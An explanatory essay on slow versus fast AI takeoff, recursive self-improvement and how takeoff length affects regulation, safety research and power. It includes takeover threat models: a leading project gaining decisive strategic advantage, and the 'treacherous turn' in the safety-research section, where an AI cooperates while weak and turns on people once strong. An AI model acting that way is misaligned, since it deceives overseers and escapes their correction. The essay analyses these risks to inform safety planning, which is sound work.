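# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and whether people and AI are already improving AI together

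## What do "slow" and "fast" takeoff mean?

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond human level in nearly all fields. People argue about how long it would take because governments and safety researchers could respond to a takeoff that lasted decades but could do very little about one that lasted a week. AI companies now use their own models in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This has led to a second debate about whether co-improvement is already happening, with people and AI systems doing this work together and each generation of AI helping to build the next.

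People use "slow takeoff" and "AI is improving itself" to mean different things. Two people can therefore agree on every event in an imagined takeoff and still disagree about whether to call it slow. They can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI is improving itself.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind both arguments dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

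I. J. Good, a mathematician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, saw the machine as more than a danger. He opened his paper by writing that human survival depends on building it early. He also called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes this passage along with Good's mistaken forecast that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century.

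Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, or the next one may be harder to make. His argument needs the further premise that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this the proportionality thesis, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes it in a survey of the field's terms. If the thesis is false, a machine twice as good at design may face a problem four times as hard, and the process slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good directly. Its models produce no explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or if a shortage of some other input holds the loop back.

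His argument also doesn't specify how fast the explosion would be. It is consistent with one that takes an afternoon or one that takes forty years. Much of the later writing on takeoff is an attempt to estimate the speed.

### By the clock, or by the economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it, expected a hard takeoff, or "foom". In that scenario a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and people came to describe his view as the "slow" one, although Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Hanson's doubt was about whether one project would pull away from all the others, not about speed. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, Hanson suggested that a world economy that doubles in about fifteen years might come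 to double in a week to a month.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) dropped most of that vocabulary and went by the clock. Bostrom starts the clock when a system is roughly at human level and stops it at strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. A moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks has no obvious home.)

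Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2014) also classified takeoffs by duration, but used only two classes. They called a takeoff over days, weeks or months fast and one over years or decades slow, which splits Bostrom's middle class between the two. They allowed a takeoff to end either with AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or with AI doing almost all economically productive work. Those two events could be years apart, since a company might have the first kind of system in a data centre while most of the world's work went on as before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, complains more generally that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are ambiguous.

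Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used a different measure, the growth of world output, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would already have changed the economy before stronger AI arrived. Barnett notes that output might never double within a year, which neither of Christiano's definitions covers, and calls this "no takeoff".

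Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 5% for Hanson's fifteen-year doubling. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and AI's output triples every year. If people produce one unit, the first one-year doubling happens as AI's output goes from one unit to three, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces only 1/81 as much as people. Over those four years the total rises from about 1.01 units to 2, slightly less than a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The example therefore just qualifies as a slow takeoff, even though AI's output grows 81-fold in four years.

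A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose AI reaches roughly human level at the start of 2040 and is far beyond it, by anyone's standard, at the start of 2043. Businesses were already using earlier systems on a large scale, and world output grows by 15% in 2039, then by 18%, 20% and 25% in the three years of the takeoff. At the start of 2043, output is slightly more than double what it was four years earlier, and it doubles again during 2043.

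In another scenario, the AI systems are exactly the same and only the world's use of them differs. Their developers use them in-house, but regulators delay their use elsewhere, and output grows by 3%, 4%, 5% and 10% over the same four years. Output is only 24% higher at the start of 2043, when the systems spread and it doubles within the year.

| Definition | What it measures | Label for the three-year takeoff |
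|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Clock time from human level to strong superintelligence | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Clock time from near-human to far beyond human | Slow |
| Christiano, with early use across the economy | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Christiano, with use held back until 2043 | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes a one-year doubling | Fast |

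Christiano's measure is sensitive to adoption, regulation and investment. For some purposes that is an advantage, because people feel the effects of AI in use and may not notice an unused capability. But it is a poor guide to what is happening inside a laboratory. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows.

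### Why "slow" misleads

Christiano's usage caught on, but it caused confusion that some of his readers found frustrating. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, he objects that people were using "slow" to mean "smooth". He thinks readers conflated the two ideas partly because Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a longer wait before it.

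Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would, on average, be faster in calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of being seriously applied to it only near the end. Scott Alexander (2023) makes a similar point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* by comparing a gradual curve with a sudden one on a graph. The gradual curve is higher at every point because partly capable systems have been speeding up research all along.

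That comparison is slightly unfair because it depends on drawing both curves so that they reach human level on the same date, which means the gradual one must start rising earlier. But a gradual takeoff might start before a sudden one and still reach human level later, or it might start next decade. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that a takeoff can be gradual, start early and be over in a few years, but that is enough to make "slow" a misleading name.

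One example is the 2023 model by Tom Davidson that Alexander discusses. Davidson avoided the words "slow" and "fast" and instead forecast how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to AI that could do all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

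Changing the adjectives has not solved the problem. Raemon would accept "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". A commenter on his post replies that any pair of opposites gives too little information, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The remedy that came out of that exchange is to state where the takeoff starts and ends, and whether it lasts months, years or decades.

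People had been using "slow" and "fast" to describe how long a takeoff lasts, how smooth it is, and when it starts. Forecasters call the time until AI reaches a given level a timeline, and it has no fixed connection to the pace of events afterwards. Another commenter on Raemon's post gives an example of a takeoff that could start late but still be smooth and short. In it, using more computing power is enough to reach superintelligence, but training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, and training the first AI able to transform the economy takes almost a third as many. These numbers are so large that the wait for either system could be very long. Progress would be smooth throughout, yet the two systems might arrive only a year apart, because a developer who can afford the smaller training run can nearly afford the larger one. A takeoff could also be jagged and long, with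 three abrupt leaps, each followed by five quiet years, spread over more than a decade.

Barnett measures smoothness separately, using a method from the researcher Katja Grace. It extends the past trend and counts how many years of ordinary progress a single advance delivered at once. An advance that delivers ten years' worth is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a low base rate for large jumps of this kind in technology, which is some reason to expect a smooth takeoff but no reason to expect a long one. The measure also depends on a judgement about which trend to extend. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecast made in 1800 from the previous century's trend would have been badly wrong even without a sudden jump.

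The three answers can still depend on one another in practice. For instance, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. We can state this empirical claim clearly only if we separate when takeoff starts from how long it lasts.

### Four claims in "AI is improving itself"

The other overloaded phrase hides four claims:

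- AI helps with AI R&D.
- That help makes AI R&D measurably faster.
- The speed-up sustains itself.
- AI R&D no longer needs people.

The usual technical term, recursive self-improvement, does not distinguish slow takeoff from fast takeoff. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI development, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that rival definitions agree only that the term refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that develops its own successor with full autonomy.

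Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the loosest of these usages, since Cunningham and colleagues remark that AI has had feedback loops for a long time, as most technologies arguably do. It had not happened under Favaro and Clark's usage by June 2026, when they wrote "We are not there yet". According to Cunningham's survey, Clark's newsletter that same month described both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity gets a compounding boost. Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using the term for technical purposes. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration.

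Technical papers have the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complain that words such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" are used for fundamentally different ambitions. A model that redrafts an answer before showing it to the user has improved that answer but may be no better at the next question, which is very different from a model that conducts AI research. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AIs that do research develop better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Even the "easy" kind assumes that AIs have already replaced human researchers.

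AI can help researchers without speeding up AI progress. Uplift is the amount of work done with AI divided by the amount done without it, so a programmer who finishes twice as much code with an AI assistant has an uplift of two on that task. But if the rest of the team is waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips, the next model may arrive no sooner. So evidence that researchers use AI heavily, or even that they get more done, is not by itself evidence that AI is improving faster.

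A measurable speed-up may not sustain itself. If an AI assistant doubled the pace of a whole laboratory but later versions added nothing further, the laboratory would continue at twice its old pace without getting any faster. For Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or the computing power used for training. This is a demanding test because those inputs have been growing, and growth in spending can look exactly like a feedback loop from outside. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the pace of progress may not show whether the loop is self-amplifying. In its model, the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and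 progress can be rapid without any self-amplification.

Under these definitions, self-sustaining acceleration and the end of human involvement need not arrive together, though people tend to assume they do. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that human labour does not grow, so a company with a constant staff of a thousand researchers would meet it if its AI systems made each year's progress faster than the last. Removing people does not guarantee acceleration either. AI could take over every research task and progress could still fail to accelerate, because improvements might get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Good does not address this possibility in his argument. Cunningham and colleagues also reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is stricter than what Good described, so a self-sustaining acceleration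 need not be an explosion in their sense.

Co-improvement covers AI that helps with AI R&D and AI that measurably speeds it up, and it can include a speed-up that sustains itself. It excludes only AI R&D done without people. Eric Drexler, as summarised by Barnett, treats this as a matter of degree. At one end of his scale, the entire world works to improve a system, and at the other, a single system improves only itself, with almost no outside help.

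"No longer needs people" has more than one meaning. Ajeya Cotra, in definitions that Cunningham collects, asks what would happen to a field's output if all the humans left. At "adequacy", AI could barely keep the field going without them. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", the field would do better without the humans. A laboratory at adequacy could therefore continue without its researchers, but it would make less progress. This remains true until supremacy, so co-improvement could continue well after AI had become the larger contributor.

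## Why does it matter whether a takeoff takes years or decades?

People deal with a new technology in rounds. Someone notices a problem, a government or company decides what to do, the decision takes effect, and people see whether it worked. A takeoff that lasts decades leaves time for many rounds, while one that lasts a few years may not leave time for any. The length also affects how much a developer gains from being a few months ahead, how safety researchers learn, and whether workers and schools have time to adjust. But some dangers grow with time, so a longer takeoff isn't better in every respect.

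### How many rounds of response fit in

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, gives an idea of how long a round takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The duties on "high-risk" systems start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit checks, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a one-year delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

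If a takeoff lasts three years and the Commission proposes a law like this on the first day, the takeoff ends about three months before the law enters into force and more than three and a half years before any high-risk duty applies. In a thirty-year takeoff, four such laws could go from proposal to application one after another, and each could correct the mistakes of the one before.

Europe has moved faster on the most capable AI than the high-risk dates suggest. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not delay them. Changing an existing law is also much quicker than passing a new one. The Commission introduced the amendment in November 2025, as The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* reports, and it was in force by 27 July 2026.

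| Response | Time from proposal | Complete rounds in 3 years | Complete rounds in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment enters into force | 8 months | 4 | More than 40 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months | 0 | 7 |
| High-risk duties apply, stand-alone systems | 6 years 7 months | 0 | 4 |
| High-risk duties apply, AI in products | 7 years 3 months | 0 | 4 |

Four amendments in three years is less reassuring than it sounds, since this one passed quickly partly because it mainly postponed obligations. Lawmakers fast-tracked it because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained more time. The amendment did add two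 new prohibitions, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, so a fair guess is that adding a narrow rule to an existing law takes about a year.

A distant deadline also changes what companies do before it arrives. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system put on the market before December 2027 may stay outside the law indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warns that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems first. If takeoff took thirty years, few systems from before the deadline would still matter by the end. If it took three, they could be a large share of the systems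 in use, although developers revise their leading models so often that many might count as substantially altered and so come under the law.

Regulators can act faster than legislators if they already have the powers they need. The amendment lets the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, investigate some systems, demand information, carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. An inspection might take weeks, so dozens could fit into three years, but only if the office is already set up and has inspectors.

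### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts three months, the developer's AI goes from human level to far beyond it with three months left before the rival reaches human level. If takeoff lasts three years, the developer is a sixth of the way through when the rival starts. If it lasts thirty years, the developer is only a sixtieth of the way through.

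We can put rough numbers on this by supposing that AI becomes 1,000 times more capable during the takeoff, growing at a steady percentage rate. The six-month lead then makes the leader's AI up to 1,000 times as capable as the rival's in the three-month case, about 3.2 times as capable in the three-year case, and 12% more capable in the thirty-year case. A few rivals who joined forces could probably contain a project whose AI was 12% more capable than theirs, and almost certainly couldn't contain one whose AI was 1,000 times as capable, but it's much harder to say what would happen at 3.2 times.

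Many people who expected a takeoff over years also expected rivals to keep one another in check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world, whether or not they choose to. Kokotajlo assumed, for the sake of argument, that the future would be as Paul Christiano described it, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

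Kokotajlo argued from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that on several occasions in the past three centuries the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those thirty years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. A six-month lead would then equal 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress. (Kokotajlo gives 15 to 150, which doesn't match his own speed-up.) It would reach thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

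One objection is that, to pull ahead, a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would only have to keep more secrets than anyone else, because it could use its own hidden discoveries along with everything that others published. He didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research sped up by that much. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

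Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 50 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the rival is six months behind. If research becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival needs 18 days to find the same 50 ideas. The leader would need 500 secret ideas to stay six months ahead.

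He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. So a lead tends to disappear during a takeoff that lasts years unless the leader produces a large share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if one company had it at the beginning.

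The correction weakens his case but doesn't settle the matter. A commenter asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, the relevant measure is the growing distance between the two cars, and a takeoff over a few years becomes more dangerous again. He also points out that a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war, because it might gain control of one through lobbying and activism that its AI had made far more effective.

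### How safety research learns

Researchers can learn to make AI safe by trial and error. They build a system, find out how it misbehaves, and test a fix on the next one. If a takeoff is too fast for that, they have to solve the problem in advance, for systems they have never seen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call research done in advance nearsighted, because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take and today's work may not help. They estimate that work done during a longer takeoff, by people who can see what they are dealing with, could be several times more valuable.

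Suppose each round of trial and error takes six months. A three-month takeoff leaves no time for a complete round, a three-year takeoff allows six, and a thirty-year takeoff allows sixty. Each round is also easier in a longer takeoff. If AI becomes a thousand times more capable over the takeoff, as in the earlier example, then in the three-year case each remedy has to work on a system about 3.2 times as capable as the one it was developed on. In the thirty-year case, the next system is only 12% more capable. AI could shorten the rounds by helping with the research, but some kinds of misbehaviour may take months of use to show up.

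Learning by trial and error works only if people survive the failures and the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Extra time guarantees neither. The usual example of a failure that meets neither condition is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. Sixty rounds of testing such an AI might all give good results and create a false sense of security. More time would still help if researchers used it to find ways of detecting an AI's intentions that don't rely on its behaviour.

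### How jobs, schools and institutions adjust

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They point out that this speed matters because people can't think or learn ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If events happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

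A student who starts a four-year degree as a three-year takeoff begins will graduate into a world where AI is already far beyond human level. If takeoff lasts thirty years, much of the workforce retires during it, so an occupation can shrink mainly because fewer young people enter it. Schools have time to change what they teach and see how the first graduates do, and governments have time to redesign tax systems that now depend on wages.

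People may adjust in unhelpful ways, however. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for human skills because they expect AI to replace them. This can begin well before AI can do the work, and it makes replacement more likely because fewer people are then good at the job. Existing rules also encourage replacement. Employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for human workers, but AI had few equivalent costs when the paper was written. A government with decades to act could remove this imbalance, but if it waited, employers would respond to the wrong incentives for decades.

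### Is a longer takeoff safer?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a good outcome is more likely if the takeoff lasts years or decades. One reason is that safety research would be better aimed, but they put more weight on how many more people would work on safety. They expect that once the danger seemed imminent, public support for this work could match or exceed support for work on climate change. The total amount of work might then be hundreds of times what had come before. Research is less useful when many people do it at the same time, because they can't build much on each other's results, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the quantity to outweigh this. A longer takeoff also leaves more time for one result to lead to another.

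Even if a takeoff lasts long enough for a large response, people have to notice it before they can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that they won't, because a long series of modest advances may never lead them to agree that something serious is happening.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a longer takeoff to leave many actors with powerful AI, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They aren't sure whether this is good overall. The balance of power would stay closer to what it is now, and a flaw in one system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. But the outcome may depend on the least careful actor. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a reckless group that uses engineered bioweapons for blackmail. A safe AI would also have to compete with dangerous systems already in use while staying safe itself,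 whereas one that arrived before any others might only have to help people stop dangerous systems from appearing.

Competition can also make companies and countries less cautious, and a longer takeoff gives it more time to do so. If safety measures slow some of them down, those that skip the measures get ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the more conscientious then lower their own standards to keep up.

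How much this matters depends on whether the risk comes with each year or with each step in capability. If every year carries a 2% chance that somebody's carelessness causes a catastrophe, the total risk is about 6% over three years and about 45% over thirty. A thirty-year takeoff would need an annual risk of about 0.2% to be as safe as the three-year one. But if the danger comes from moving to a more capable system before anyone understands the last one, both takeoffs involve the same steps, and the longer one allows ten times as long to prepare for each. Both kinds of risk probably exist. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case is strongest if preparation makes each step much less dangerous.

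### Losing control gradually

People usually fear a takeoff over weeks or months because an AI or its owner might seize power before anyone could react. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power permanently without any sudden jump in capabilities and without any AI trying to take over. Economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose the income that gives businesses a reason to serve them.

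Governments would depend on people less as well. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil or other resource income and have less need to listen to their citizens because they hardly tax them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who are willing to obey, and AI could take over those jobs too. The state could protect people's incomes by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

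People might not resist in time because their lives could be improving. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the economy grows, public services get better, and people stay rich in absolute terms while their influence shrinks. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure from each other.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that a society would slide into this scenario without serious opposition. He objects that its only feedback makes things worse. Real societies also produce protest movements and political conflict, which can slow a technology down or reverse its spread. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

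Jedlička is right that the scenario isn't inevitable, and that the paper says much more about pressures towards AI than about the people who would push back. But it does discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and even revolution. It argues that these work because employers and governments need people, and that AI would make them less effective. So the timing of the opposition matters a great deal. A strike is powerful when a company can't replace the workers, but the same strike may achieve nothing ten years later, once AI can do their jobs.

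Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a takeoff of decades, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it as something that could happen during very rapid growth. The risk is therefore a weak reason to prefer a short takeoff, though a better reason not to assume that a long one will turn out well by itself, since extra years help only if people use them while they still have some influence.

### What people can't leave until AI can help

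If AI will soon be far better than people at solving problems, it may seem wasteful to work on most of them now. The argument is that people should concentrate on making sure AI does what they intend, because nothing else will matter if they fail, and AI can handle the rest if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in starting a large new effort to search for drugs by hand if AI is about to make the search much faster.

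They argue that it fails for problems that arrive before the help does. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and they would then control the far more capable AI that came later. Other problems take a long time to solve, however good the advice is. Countries need years to negotiate treaties, and people need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get. Politicians and chief executives often stay in their posts for years, so those in charge when a three-year takeoff begins may well still be there when it ends.

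Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China could each promise that, if they develop it first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, because going from nothing to a fifth matters more than any later gain of the same size.

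Some of these arguments depend more than others on the length of the takeoff. Slow institutions are a much smaller problem if the takeoff lasts thirty years, which is long enough to negotiate a treaty and train a generation of officials. But rivals lose the chance to strike a bargain as soon as the winner becomes obvious, and that could happen early in a takeoff of any length.

### Planning without knowing the length

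Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, so people have to decide which case to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that technical safety research concentrate on takeoffs lasting days, weeks or months, even though they hope for a longer one. Far fewer people would work on safety in a short takeoff, so each extra contribution would count for more.

This effect could be large. Suppose safety researchers do 100 units of work in total if the takeoff is short and 10,000 if it is long, and that each doubling of the total does the same amount of good. One extra unit does 100 times as much good in the short case. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance of a short takeoff should still expect a unit aimed at the short case to do about eleven times as much good as one aimed at the long case. The advantage disappears only if the chance of a short takeoff is below about 1%.

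The assumption about doublings is the weak point. A commenter on their essay suggested that the benefits might follow an S-shaped curve instead. If a short takeoff is almost hopeless with 100 units of work, it may still be almost hopeless with 101, and the extra unit would do more good in a scenario closer to the tipping point. Another participant replied that nobody understands the problem well enough to be confident about where that point is, so the adjustment should be modest. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing a project, but it is a poor reason for everyone to work on the short case, because the advantage shrinks as more people do.

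Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't think the same reasoning applies to strategy, because strategic decisions can change how likely a short takeoff is. Their example is "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand, so a researcher who took a short takeoff for granted would want to avoid it. But being hard to understand might also make the system worse at rapidly improving itself. That would make a short takeoff less likely, which they suggest could be a reason to prefer neuromorphic AI. They also worry that warnings about recursive self-improvement could encourage people to try it.

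Kokotajlo now works on lengthening the process, and has co-written a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence called "AI 2040". According to Lawfare, "AI 2040" imagines the United States and China becoming extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

Several measures would be useful whether a takeoff lasted three years or thirty. Governments can agree in advance on an event that triggers a response, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. This saves months of argument in a fast takeoff and makes gradual change harder to overlook in a slow one. Governments can also let officials who do sensitive work use the best AI systems, which procurement and privacy rules often prevent. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy and how many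 major company decisions AI makes. They also propose taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. However, they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

A law can't do much in a slow or fast takeoff if nobody is ready to apply it. The Decoder quotes a lawyer, Joerg Heidrich, who thinks meeting the AI Act's original August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems was practically impossible. Europe had time to postpone it, but in a three-year takeoff, a sixteen-month postponement would use up almost half of the time available.

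Other measures may help in one case and do harm in the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to the most advanced AI, and data centres and chip production to be spread across democratic countries, so that nobody can use a lead to seize power. These measures are most urgent in a takeoff of months or a few years. Over decades, the same openness gives more people the chance to be careless and more competitors a reason to cut corners. As a partial compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest giving people wide access to AI advice but blocking particular kinds of dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon.

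## Were people and machines already improving each other before modern AI?

Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that humanity and its tools, taken together, have long been improving themselves. People have always used their tools to make better ones, so AI that helps build better AI would continue a process that has been running for centuries. Growth has been fairly steady in recent generations and may stay that way, but that depends on what limited the old process and whether AI would remove the limit.

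### Two plans from the early 1960s

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he first expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500".

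In the partnership Licklider described, people set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the calculations, plot the graphs and test the models. People also handle rare situations that the program doesn't cover. He didn't count some large control systems of his day, in which the remaining operators mostly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. He regarded these as failed attempts at full automation.

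He based his hopes partly on a study of himself. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant.

If a computer had done all of that 85% instantly, Licklider would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. A better computer wouldn't have sped him up further, because the other 15% was his own thinking. The benefit might have been larger, since he admitted that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they involved, and a computer would have let him attempt different ones. But these figures come from one person, and he said the sampling was inadequate.

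The computers Licklider described make people better at thinking, but his argument doesn't rely on people using that advantage to make better computers. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, added this step in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their equipment, language and methods. He thought intelligence probably wasn't what limited people's effectiveness, so improving the other parts of the system could help a lot.

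Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They were easy to test because a program either works or doesn't. They could also use their own results, since a programmer who builds a better programming tool can build the next tool with it. Engelbart called this the "regenerative" feature of his plan. He proposed having four to six people work on getting better at the programming their own research required. They would build quick, rough tools first and use them to tackle harder problems. If they saw no obvious gains after a year or so, they would switch to more scientific methods. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for everyone else.

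The plan clearly describes a feedback loop but doesn't establish how strong it would be. Suppose the first round of tools makes the programmers 10% more productive, the second adds 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Each round helps with the next, but the programmers' total productivity gain never exceeds about 21%.

### Computers that design computers

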